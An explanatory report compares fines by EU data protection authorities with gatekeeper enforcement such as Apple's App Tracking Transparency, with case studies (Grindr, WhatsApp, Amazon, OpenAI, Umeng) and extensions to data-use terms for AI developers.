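# Gatekeepers or fines: enforcing data-use rules on AI developers through app stores and APIs

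## Two ways to enforce a data-use rule

A data-use rule limits what a company may do with data after obtaining it. Some of these rules are laws. A regulator enforces them, usually by investigating a company after the event and fining it. Others are data-use terms: rules, in a contract or a platform's policy, on what someone may do with data, or with the outputs of an AI model, after obtaining them. The enforcer of a data-use term is often a gatekeeper, a company that controls access to a channel others need, such as an app store, and can shut out those who break its rules. (The EU's Digital Markets Act uses "gatekeeper" more narrowly, for large platforms that the European Commission has formally designated.)

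AI developers, the companies that train AI models or build products on them, are subject to both kinds of rules. But the best-documented cases come from mobile advertising, where regulators and Apple have both acted against apps that track their users across other companies' apps.

### How tracking works

Tracking means joining records that different companies hold about the same person. Apple's *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, a 2022 talk for developers, uses the example of Pal About, a fictional app for finding nearby places. Pal About records that a user searched for waffles. Another company's food delivery app has a record of the same user ordering late at night, and sends it to Pal About with the user's email address. Pal About also has that address, so it can join the two records and show the user an ad for a restaurant that serves breakfast all day.

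Under Apple's definition this is tracking, because Pal About linked its own data with another company's data for advertising. It would not have counted if the same company had owned both apps. Passing data to a data broker, a company that sells personal information about people it has no direct dealings with, counts as tracking whatever the broker does with the data.

An email address can link a user's activity in two apps only if the user gave both the same address. The Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA) avoids this problem because it is a random number, unique to each device, that the iPhone's operating system supplies to apps. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IDFA lets companies follow a user across sessions in one app and from one app to another.

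### The regulator's route

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for everything they do with personal data, meaning any data that can relate to an individual. Consent is one possible basis, and according to Kollnig and colleagues, app tracking usually needs it. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, separately requires consent to tracking. Most tracking without permission was therefore already unlawful in Europe before Apple acted against it.

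National data protection authorities, which are independent of their governments, enforce the rules. They handle complaints and, according to the European Commission's *Enforcement* page, can also open investigations on their own initiative, demand information and enter a company's premises. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. A company with no European establishment has to deal with each national authority separately.

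An authority that finds a breach can issue a reprimand, order a change to a practice by a set date, ban processing, or impose a fine, according to *Data Protection Authority & you*, a guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the heads of the national authorities sit. An order to stop, change or delete something is a corrective order, and an authority can issue one with or without a fine.

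Article 83 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), limits the fines. A company that breaches the basic principles, including the conditions for consent, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The 4% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €20 million, while one with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €400 million. A lower limit of €10 million or 2% applies to failings that are more organisational, such as not appointing a data protection officer. Within these limits, the authority considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional, and what the company gained from it.

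EU lawmakers are revising the GDPR. In October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on their position. That position would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

The case of Grindr, a dating app mainly for gay men and other LGBTQ people, illustrates the whole process. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that Grindr was passing its users' data to advertising companies. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, and since Grindr had no lead authority in Europe, the Norwegian regulator could act alone. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr LLC* (2021), the data included GPS location, age, gender, the phone's advertising identifier and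 the fact that the person used Grindr. The regulator treated the last item as especially sensitive because it strongly indicates that someone belongs to a sexual minority.

The regulator held that Grindr's users had not given valid consent by accepting a privacy policy, and in December 2021 it fined the company 65 million Norwegian kroner, then about €6.5 million. A court later agreed that the consent was invalid. According to the ruling, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, users had no real freedom of choice because they could only accept the policy or give up the app. Grindr contested the fine before an appeals board and two courts, and the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025) reports that the second court upheld it in October 2025.

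The sharing ran from July 2018 to April 2020, ending about twenty months before the regulator imposed the fine. By then the data could have spread widely. PPC Land notes that one of Grindr's advertising partners had 160 partners of its own, one of which reserved the right to share information with 4,000 more. A fine punishes the company that shared the data and may deter others, but it does not retrieve data that has already been shared.

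### The gatekeeper's route

An app store is an online shop where people find and install software for their phones. Apple runs the one on the iPhone. Developers can also use rival marketplaces in the EU and Japan. Elsewhere, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* suggest a website as the alternative.

Apple's staff examine each app before it goes on sale in the App Store, a step known as app review. The developer must give reviewers full access, including a demo account if the app needs a login, and keep its servers running during the review. Apple can reject the app or, if a breach is discovered later, remove it from sale and expel the developer from its programme. Apple also checks apps that reach iPhones through rival marketplaces in the EU, using a shorter list of rules that includes those on privacy.

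App Tracking Transparency (ATT) is the rule that Apple added in April 2021: an app must ask permission before tracking its user across other companies' apps and websites. It works like this:

1. The app calls a function in Apple's software, and the phone displays a prompt with a line from the developer explaining why it wants to track.
2. The user allows tracking or refuses. The phone remembers the answer for that app, and the user can change it in the settings at any time.
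3. The app asks the phone for the IDFA. As Apple's *AdSupport* documentation sets out, it receives either the device's unique number or a string of zeros.

An app may not withhold features from users who refuse, so it cannot offer the kind of bargain that Grindr did. The developer's country and size do not matter, because the phone treats every outside app the same way. However, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, pointed out that the ATT rules do not cover Apple's own practice of combining user data across its services.

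### Technical blocks and written rules

ATT contains two kinds of restriction. One is a technical block. When an app tries to read the IDFA without permission, the software withholds it and returns a string of zeros, so nobody needs to catch the app.

Apple's ban on linking users by email address is a written rule, so enforcing it depends on someone noticing a breach and acting on it. If a user refuses tracking, the rule forbids Pal About from matching that user's address with the food delivery company's records, but nothing on the phone prevents this. The rule also applies if the companies first hash the addresses (convert them into scrambled codes that still match each other), though hashing can make the match harder for an outsider to recognise.

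A written rule also covers fingerprinting, which means recognising a device from a combination of technical details, such as its settings, location and network connection, without any assigned identifier. Apple forbids it in the agreement that every developer signs, even where the user has allowed tracking. A technical block would be hard to build because apps need many of the same details for ordinary purposes, such as using the phone's language setting to choose which language to display.

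Some of the forbidden conduct happens off the phone. In another of Apple's examples, Pal About's server passes a user's interests to a data broker, and the rule applies even though the phone never contacts the broker. Apple's reviewers see the app but not the server, and Kollnig and colleagues question how far Apple can enforce its policies against server-side code.

A gatekeeper can block access to data without having to detect violations, but only if it controls the data and can withhold it without doing too much harm. A written rule can forbid anything, but its effect depends on how likely violations are to be discovered and what happens to violators. Apple can remove the app of a developer who breaks a written rule, but only after someone discovers the violation. A data protection authority is in much the same position, since the GDPR is also a written rule.

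A French case shows how an app publisher can use an identifier for advertising even after a user refuses tracking. *Mobile games*, by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, describes its tests of the mobile game publisher Voodoo's apps on an iPhone in 2021 and 2022. When a player refused tracking in Apple's prompt, Voodoo displayed a second screen confirming that advertising tracking was off. It then read the Identifier for Vendors, a number Apple supplies so that a publisher can recognise a user across its own apps, and used it for advertising. The player's refusal did not switch this number off.

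Voodoo may not have broken Apple's tracking rule, because the number covers only one publisher's apps and Apple's definition of tracking requires data from another company. French law has no such requirement. In December 2022 the CNIL fined Voodoo €3 million under the French Data Protection Act rather than the GDPR, and ordered it to obtain consent within three months or pay €20,000 for each day of delay. Voodoo added a consent window in time, and the CNIL closed the order in July 2023 (CNIL, *Mobile games*, 2023).

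### Data-use terms for AI

Three kinds of data-use term matter most for AI developers and the companies around them.

**App stores limit what apps may send to AI models.** Many apps with AI features send what the user types or photographs to another company's model and display the reply. Apple's guidelines require an app to disclose when it shares personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get the user's explicit permission first. Apple added the mention of AI in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Apple tightens App review rules on AI data sharing* (2025). In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer quotes a rejection under this rule. The reviewers could judge the app only from the outside. After trying it on an iPad, they wrote that it "appears to share" personal data with an AI service without disclosing what it sends and to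 whom, or asking permission.

**Data platforms limit what AI developers may do with user data.** A data platform gives outside developers access to its users' data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's service or data. A social network might let a developer fetch public posts through its API to build a search tool, but forbid the developer to train an AI model on them. Such terms are older than the AI boom. Apple forbids developers to use data from HealthKit, the API through which iPhone apps read health data, for advertising or data mining, or to let third parties do so.

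**Model providers limit what customers may do with outputs.** A model provider sells access to its AI model through an API, which lets the customer's software send questions and get answers back. Providers typically restrict distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A customer does this by sending the model a great many questions, saving the answers, and training its own model to give similar ones. The customer can thereby reproduce part of the stronger model's ability for much less than that model cost to develop. The provider's terms may therefore allow a customer to use the answers in its products but forbid it to train a competing model on them.

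| Where the term applies | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Whom it protects | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store: data sent to AI models | The store's owner | App developers | The apps' users | Reviewers, in part, by testing the app; they cannot see what the developer's server passes on |
| Data platform: use of data from its API | The platform | Outside developers, including AI developers | The platform's users, and the platform's own business | The platform sees what a developer fetches; only the developer, and those it works with, see what happens next |
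| Model provider: use of outputs | The provider | Its customers | Mainly the provider | The provider sees the questions and answers; the training happens on the customer's machines |

The differences in the fourth column affect how hard a gatekeeper is likely to try to enforce a rule. A model provider that polices distillation protects its own product. An app store that polices what apps send to AI models acts for its users and bears the burden of enforcement, including the loss of any popular app it removes. A data platform has mixed motives, because it may want to sell the data its users want kept private.

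The same column is relevant to whether a regulator could step in. A data protection authority can act when someone's messages are sent to an AI company without permission, whether or not an app store forbids it. It can also act on much of what a developer might do with personal data from a platform. It often has no grounds to act against distillation, because a model's answers about chemistry or programming need not contain personal data. In those cases, the provider has to rely on its contract and any other law it can invoke.

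Technical blocks can only partly enforce any of these terms. An iPhone can keep an app from accessing the user's contacts, a data platform can cap the number of posts a developer fetches, and a model provider can close an account. These controls act before the data or output changes hands, but the terms mostly concern what happens afterwards, when the developer or customer has its own copy or the user has already typed a message into an AI app. From then on, the gatekeeper relies on a written rule.

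## What GDPR fines have achieved

European regulators have announced more than €6 billion in GDPR fines since 2018. The companies that received the largest fines have mostly not paid them, and in March 2026 courts annulled two of the best known. In several cases a regulator's order changed a company's conduct even though the fine was overturned or never imposed. The GDPR as a whole has also somewhat reduced tracking on websites. It is harder to establish whether the fines themselves deter anyone.

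### From inquiry to payment

Grindr's case was simple by GDPR standards because one regulator could act alone. When a company has its main European office in one EU country and users in all of them, the lead authority must involve its counterparts elsewhere. WhatsApp's lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and its case went as follows:

1. In December 2018 the DPC began investigating whether WhatsApp had told its users how it shared their data with its parent company, Facebook. It acted on its own initiative, according to De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*, a law firm's note on the case.
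2. The DPC drafted a decision and sent it to the other national authorities concerned. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and several of them objected that this was too low.
3. The authorities could not agree, so the dispute went to the EDPB. In July 2021 it issued a decision that bound the DPC and required a higher fine.
4. In August 2021 the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million.
5. WhatsApp challenged the EDPB's decision at the EU's General Court, which refused to hear the case in December 2022. The EU's highest court reversed that refusal in February 2026, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), and sent the case back to the General Court, which must now decide whether the EDPB was right.
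6. WhatsApp has not yet had to pay. The DPC's fines become payable only after a court confirms them, as The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) explains.

The other authorities' objections raised the fine at least fourfold but also gave WhatsApp a second decision to challenge. According to UNN's *EU's top court allows WhatsApp to appeal multi-million privacy fines*, which cites Politico, the 2026 ruling will probably help Meta, Facebook's parent company, contest its other fines in the same way.

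Cases can be slow even before an appeal begins. In September 2026, the DPC fined Google €403 million for how it handled location data between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Some of the complaints behind the case dated from 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The fine came more than six years after the end of that period, and Google can still contest it in court.

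### What the totals count

Two law firms keep running totals of GDPR fines, and their figures differ by about €1 billion. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts the total at €7.1 billion up to 10 January 2026. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) puts it at about €6.11 billion up to 1 March.

Most of the difference probably comes from one fine of €746 million, which Luxembourg's regulator imposed on Amazon in 2021. DLA Piper finished counting before a court set that fine aside in March 2026. CMS published its report afterwards and no longer lists Amazon among the ten largest fines. CMS's total also grew by only €488 million in a year, while DLA Piper counted about €1.2 billion in new fines over a similar period. Removing Amazon's fine from CMS's total would account for nearly all of that gap.

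The rest presumably comes from differences in coverage. DLA Piper includes the United Kingdom and cannot always separate French GDPR fines from fines under other privacy rules, such as those on cookies. CMS counts only the 2,685 of the 3,062 fines in its database for which it knows the amount, the date and the company. Some countries do not publish their decisions, so CMS believes the true number of cases is much higher.

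A few cases dominate both totals. CMS calculates an average fine of €2.28 million, but a single €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, makes up about a fifth of all the money. Spain has published the most fines, but Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, accounts for more than half of DLA Piper's total.

### How much companies have paid

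By January 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed fines of €4.04 billion and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines* attributes the gap to legal challenges. The Irish Times reports that by September the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion and had still collected barely €20 million.

The privacy group noyb, which brings many GDPR complaints, puts the share of Irish fines collected at 0.6% and argues that Ireland has in practice not enforced the law against large American companies. But most of the unpaid money is under appeal, and the companies will have to pay if the courts uphold the fines. TikTok, for example, is contesting a €530 million fine from 2025 for sending users' data to China. The Irish figure is also a poor guide to how many of the thousands of smaller fines in other countries are paid,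 since companies have less reason to spend years contesting them.

Delay still makes a fine cheaper. If no interest accrues on the fine, a company that earns 5% a year on its money needs to set aside only about €71 today to pay €100 in seven years. It may also keep profiting from the conduct in the meantime if the regulator has not stopped it.

### Amazon's fine and Amazon's order

Amazon's case shows that ordering a company to change its practices can work even when a fine does not. Amazon was choosing ads based on people's online behaviour without asking for their consent. It relied instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data when its reasons outweigh the individual's interests. In July 2021 Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, rejected this argument and decided that Amazon's advertising broke the GDPR. It fined Amazon €746 million and ordered it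 to change its practices.

A Luxembourg court upheld the CNPD's decision against Amazon in March 2025, but the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026. By then, the EU's Court of Justice had clarified when regulators may impose fines. This meant the CNPD had to consider whether Amazon had been at least negligent, which it had not done. According to CMS, the Administrative Court also objected that the CNPD had fined Amazon almost automatically, without considering other sanctions. The CNPD must now decide whether to impose a new fine.

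However, the court agreed with the CNPD about the breaches. It confirmed that legitimate interests did not justify Amazon's advertising and that Amazon had not informed people properly. Amazon had obeyed the order before the court heard the case, and now relies on consent. CNPD (2026) concludes that its main action "has borne fruit". The regulator has an interest in saying so, but both sides confirmed the change at the hearing. Nobody can tell whether Amazon would have obeyed as readily without the €746 million fine.

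Defenders of the GDPR can fairly object that the money collected doesn't capture much of what a decision does. Many large fines come with a corrective order. The DPC ordered Meta in 2023 to suspend data transfers to the United States within five months, and in 2025 gave TikTok six months to bring its processing into line with the law. It also gave Google six months to comply (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google hit with €403 million GDPR fine over location tracking*). A contested decision can also set a precedent. Amazon has no fine to pay, but the court ruling in its case counts against other companies that rely on legitimate interests for similar advertising.

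### How the law has changed tracking

The best evidence on the GDPR's effects concerns the law as a whole, including the publicity around it, companies' compliance work and the threat of fines. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) used records from real people's browsers to count the trackers on 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. Trackers are pieces of software that a website includes for purposes such as advertising or measuring its audience, and they can also follow visitors from site to site.

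The researchers compared websites subject to the GDPR with a control group outside the EU, because tracking was growing everywhere and counting trackers before and after May 2018 would not have isolated the GDPR's effect. They classed a site as European if it had an EU country's web address or received most of its traffic from the EU.

| Average number of trackers per website | Before the GDPR | After the GDPR | Change |
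|---|---|---|---|
| EU websites | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Non-EU websites | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |

If the EU sites had added as many trackers as the others, they would have averaged 26.7. They averaged 22.8, a reduction of about four trackers, or 14.79%. So the GDPR slowed the growth of tracking but did not reduce it below its earlier level. More than half of the reduction came from trackers that both collect and share personal data, which pose the greatest risk to privacy. The GDPR had a limited effect on advertising trackers.

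This method assumes that tracking on the two groups of sites would have grown by the same amount without the GDPR. The researchers tested this on data from before the law took effect and found no sign that it was wrong. They acknowledge that some non-EU sites may have removed trackers to be safe, which would make the measured effect too small.

The size of the effect is uncertain, despite the precise figure of 14.79%. The margin of error runs from about one to seven fewer trackers per site. When Miller and colleagues repeated the analysis on 29,735 websites, many of which they could not observe every month, they found a reduction of only about one tracker per site. They found a reduction in every version of the analysis.

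Earlier studies found a drop in the first months and then a rebound. According to a summary by Miller and colleagues, Johnson and colleagues (2023) measured a 15% reduction after the GDPR, and Peukert and colleagues (2022) measured a 7.9% reduction among EU websites. Both also found that the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining in particular. The rebound does not necessarily contradict the longer study. In its data, the number of trackers on EU sites also dipped around May 2018 and was rising again by the end of the year, but it rose faster on sites outside the EU.

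*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026), a more recent comparison, points the same way. The researchers visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries. On the 420 sites that loaded everywhere, they recorded an average of 4.8 connections to trackers when visiting from Germany and Spain, about half the 9.7 recorded from the other eight countries. Their software never clicked on a cookie banner, so these figures apply to visitors who have not consented. Someone who clicks "accept" may get many more trackers, which are lawful if the consent is valid.

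All of these studies concern websites. They do not measure tracking in mobile apps, where Apple's rule operates.

### Whether the fines deter

A company deciding whether to break the law will consider the likely size of a fine, the chance of getting one and how soon it would have to pay. The GDPR sets a high maximum, but the chance of a fine is low. According to EDPB data in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 in total. Many cases may involve minor or unfounded complaints, so these figures do not show how likely a company is to be fined for a serious breach.

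GDPR's largest fines cannot have caused the reduction that the tracker study found. The study's data end in December 2019, a year and a half before the fines on Amazon and WhatsApp and more than three years before Meta's €1.2 billion fine. The threat of fines may have contributed, along with everything else companies did to prepare for the law, but these causes cannot be separated using the study's data.

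*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) estimated that the law reduced weekly visits to the average website by 4.9% after three months and by 10% after eighteen. The losses grew while regulators were taking their first enforcement actions. This may be because news of these actions made users more wary, or because websites found it harder to attract visitors with targeted advertising. The study measured visits, not compliance, so it is weak evidence of deterrence.

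The ten-country comparison also offers some evidence that enforcement works. Yu and colleagues rated how actively each country enforces its privacy law, and gave only Germany and Spain the highest rating. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa also require consent for tracking but rarely enforce it, and websites made more tracker connections there than in Germany and Spain. But the countries differ in many other ways, and the rating covers court rulings and regulators' general activity as well as fines. South Korea, which requires consent and enforces its law moderately, had about as much tracking on these sites as the countries that rarely enforce theirs.

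To isolate the effect of fines, a researcher would need to compare similar companies before and after a regulator fined one of them, and check whether its competitors changed their behaviour. Individual examples cannot establish that effect. In *Are data protection fines effective?*, Linkomies (2025) describes how Vodafone cooperated with the regulator, improved its processes and paid, but asks whether large companies worry more about their reputation or share price than about the fine.

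### Fines on AI developers

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had failed to report a data breach and had not checked users' ages. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine and an order that OpenAI run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

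The court decided the case on jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so each national authority could act against it. In February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings, the DPC recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base and became its lead authority. The court held that an unfinished case must then move to the new lead authority, rejecting the Garante's argument that this applied only to continuing breaches. PPC Land reports that other national authorities with open investigations had already passed their files to the DPC.

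An AI developer from outside Europe can therefore take a case away from the authority investigating it by setting up an office in another EU country before the final decision. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI intended this. The DPC is now responsible for the questions about ChatGPT's training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the judgment, noted that the Garante might still appeal.

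The Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI €20 million. Clearview, also American, built a face-recognition database from photos it gathered on the web, and authorities in France, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it too. CMS mentions the action against Luka and Cross-Border Data Forum mentions a €20 million fine on Clearview, but neither reports whether the companies appealed or paid, so these fines may not be final or collected. A regulator may also struggle to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe.

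The strongest defence of the regulators' record on AI is what they achieved without a lasting fine. In March 2023, ten days after the ChatGPT data breach, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks. The Garante announced the fine almost twenty-one months after the ban, and the court annulled it about fifteen months later.

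The Cross-Border Data Forum describes two similar successes in Ireland. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. About a month later, X agreed to stop permanently.

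A gatekeeper could not easily have achieved the same result. Meta and X already held the posts on their own servers, so an app store could not have cut off their access to them, and both companies control the APIs that others use to reach their data. The GDPR also applies to Apple and Google, which own the two main app stores.

Agreements of this kind settle what one company will do, but without a formal decision no court rules on what the law requires, and other developers learn less about what they are allowed to do. They also don't show how much the power to fine contributed. Meta and X may have given way because they feared a fine, but a ban or a court order would also have stopped them from using the data, and much sooner than a fine.

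On 4 December 2026 the DPC announced another set of commitments, from several technology companies that had planned to train their models on private messages. Their AI agents could read these messages after a user connected an email or messaging account, and the people who wrote to that user would probably not know that an agent had access. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), the companies have agreed not to train on private communications. The DPC says it will make sure they comply. An outsider could not easily see a breach, because the training would take place on the companies' own machines, but the DPC, unlike an app store, can use its powers of inspection to check.

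## What App Tracking Transparency has achieved

Apple's block on the IDFA works. In tests of more than 1,600 apps, the share that sent out the identifier fell from 26.0% to none. The share of American iPhone advertising that companies could tie to an IDFA fell from about 73% to 18%. The written rule against fingerprinting has been less effective. Researchers found nine apps sharing a substitute identifier, told Apple, and found some apps still retrieving one eleven weeks later. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram became less effective and small online shops lost sales, but most app developers carried on much as before. It is less clear whether ATT led them to collect more data about their own users.

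### What the prompt changed

Before ATT, an app could read the IDFA unless the user had opted out in the phone's settings. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) describe what replaced this in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*. Since April 2021, an app has received the real number only when four things are true:

1. The user is an adult. Apple does not let apps ask anyone under 18.
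2. The user has not switched off tracking requests for the whole phone.
3. The app asks. Its developer can choose the moment, for instance when a player reaches a new level in a game, but cannot redesign the prompt or show it again to someone who has refused.
4. The user taps "Allow Tracking" rather than "Ask App Not to Track".

If any of these fails, the app gets zeros, so a developer who never asks for permission gets the same result as one whose users all refuse.

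The word "Ask" on the refusal button is accurate because the phone withholds the IDFA but can only pass on the user's request not to track by other means.

The block reached people as they updated their phones. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) shows that few users installed the new software until June 2021, when Apple began urging them to update. ATT therefore took months to have its full effect, while the largest GDPR cases have taken years.

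### Testing the block

Kollnig and colleagues compared two versions of 1,759 apps, one from before Apple's new rules and one from after. They started with 12,000 free apps from the British App Store, which they had collected for an earlier study. In October 2021 they downloaded the new versions of the apps that developers had updated to comply with the rules.

They opened each app on a real iPhone, left it alone for 30 seconds and recorded what it sent over the internet. The old versions ran on a phone with tracking left on, as it was by default, and the new versions on a phone set to refuse all tracking. They also searched each app's code for tracking libraries, ready-made software that developers build into their apps, usually from an advertising or analytics company. Seventy-four apps failed to install or run properly, so the results cover 1,685.

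| | Before ATT | After ATT |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the IDFA | 26.0% | 0% |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Average number of tracking libraries per app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking companies' internet addresses contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The first row is as clear a result as this kind of research produces. It shows that the block works when tracking is refused, but not how many people refuse, because the newer phone refused tracking automatically.

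It also allows a rare direct comparison between ATT and the law. The apps were British, and British law had required consent for tracking since well before ATT. Yet about a quarter of the old versions sent the IDFA within 30 seconds of opening, before anyone had touched the screen. A change to the phone's software stopped this practice, which the law had not done.

The other rows of the table show little change, or change in the wrong direction. ATT changed what the trackers received but left the trackers in place, so it would look like a failure if judged by the number of trackers, which is how researchers measured the GDPR's effect on websites. These counts are also crude, because the most common "tracking library" in the sample was Apple's own tool for measuring ads without the IDFA, and much of the increase in addresses contacted probably came from Google reorganising its services.

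Some developers gave up the IDFA without asking users for permission. About half the apps (50.8%) contained the code needed to read it, both before and after ATT. Only 24.7% of the new versions declared that they might ask for permission, and the rest could no longer get the IDFA from users with up-to-date software.

The study covered only apps that existed before ATT, and it observed each app for half a minute without anyone using it, so it missed whatever happens during use. Later evidence suggests that the block has lasted, though. *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets* (Kesler, Skiera and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 comparison of 852 apps available on both iPhones and Android phones. The same apps passed on an advertising identifier much more often on Android, where Google has no equivalent of Apple's prompt.

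### The Umeng identifier

Nine of the apps that Kollnig and colleagues tested obtained a substitute for the IDFA through software from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The apps sent information about the phone to Umeng's server, which returned an identifier that all nine could share. The test phone's IDFA was all zeros, as it should have been, but companies could use Umeng's identifier instead.

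Deriving an identifier this way broke Apple's rule against fingerprinting. The researchers reported their findings on 17 November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate.

Kollnig and colleagues downloaded a range of apps again on 1 February 2022. Some still fetched an identifier from the same address. Others now contacted a different Umeng address and added another layer of encryption, so the researchers could no longer read the exchange. The messages were about the same size as before. The researchers concluded that the practice had probably continued but was now hidden.

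They could not establish whether Apple eventually stopped it. They did not see the same behaviour when they tried about ten apps on the next version of iOS, but ten apps may have been too few to find it, and Apple gave them no further details.

Nine apps out of 1,685 is about half of one percent, and that is a minimum. The researchers could not tell what many of the apps' transmissions contained, and a company that matches users entirely on its own servers leaves no trace on the phone. Many more apps sent details that could help someone recognise a phone, though sending them is not in itself a breach.

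Blocking the IDFA did not require anyone to detect a breach. In this case, outsiders had to notice the breach and then rely on Apple to act, and the company they had reported could change its methods in the meantime.

Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether apps obey Apple's rules, because the protections that keep attackers out of an iPhone also make checking harder. To read the apps' traffic, the researchers had to break those protections, which is known as jailbreaking. When they wrote, nobody had published a way to jailbreak the newer software, so they could not repeat the full test on it.

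Apple added to its written rules in 2024 by introducing privacy manifests, files in which developers declare, among other things, whether an app tracks people and which tracking addresses it contacts. These declarations are not always accurate. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found that 23 of the 84 apps with a manifest declared no tracking but sent data to known tracking addresses. In December 2025 the advertising commentary site Mobile Dev Memo still carried an article headed "Does Apple police fingerprinting?"

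### Why 18% and 38% can both be right

Kraft and colleagues provide the best estimate of how many people ATT made impossible to track with the IDFA. They used records from a company that buys mobile advertising space for advertisers, covering about 30 billion ads a day in 19 countries. One of the three researchers, Koschella, runs a company of this kind.

In the United States, 73% of ads on Apple devices came with a usable IDFA in the weeks before ATT. The share fell to 18% in the six months from October 2021, by which time most people had updated their phones. On Android the share stayed at about 94% throughout, so a general change in the advertising market cannot explain the fall. Across all 19 countries the average fall was 46 percentage points, and the smallest was 24 points, in Indonesia.

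The measurement firm Adjust published a much higher number in *Mobile App Use Grew Globally In 2025 With Continued Move To Multi-Platform* (2026). It put the worldwide opt-in rate at 38% in early 2026. The two figures answer different questions, as the American data for single days before and after ATT make clear. Each percentage below is a share of the users who remain after the row above:

| Condition | 1 April 2021 | 31 March 2022 |
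|---|---|---|
| The user is an adult | 93% | 93% |
| The user has not opted out for the whole phone | 79% | 54% |
| The app asks for permission | Not needed | 93% |
| The user agrees | Not needed | 36% |
| **Users whom apps can track with the IDFA** | **74%** | **17%** |

Adjust counts opt-ins only "among iOS users who permit tracking requests", so its 38% corresponds to the 36% in the fourth row and leaves out everyone who has switched off requests for the whole phone. That group more than doubled in a year, from 21% to 46% of American adults in the data. Even if 38% of the people asked had agreed and nothing else in the table had changed, apps could have tracked only about 18% of users.

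These percentages also give more weight to people who see more ads, because Kraft and colleagues counted ads rather than phones. Adjust's rate is a worldwide figure for the apps in its own data, so the match between 36% and 38% is partly luck.

The opt-in rate measured by Adjust rose from 16% in May 2021 to 25% in the firm's 2022 report, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. It reached 35% in early 2025. AppsFlyer, a rival, has put the worldwide rate at 50%, according to *IDFA in 2026* by the marketing agency Moburst. The two firms collect data from different apps and users.

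The opt-in rate can rise without any increase in tracking. If apps ask 100 people and 36 agree, the rate is 36%. If 28 of those who refused then switch off the prompts altogether, the rate rises to 36 out of 72, or 50%, although apps can still track only the same 36 people. Kraft and colleagues found that where more people had opted out for the whole phone, a larger share of the remaining users said yes, which is consistent with this effect.

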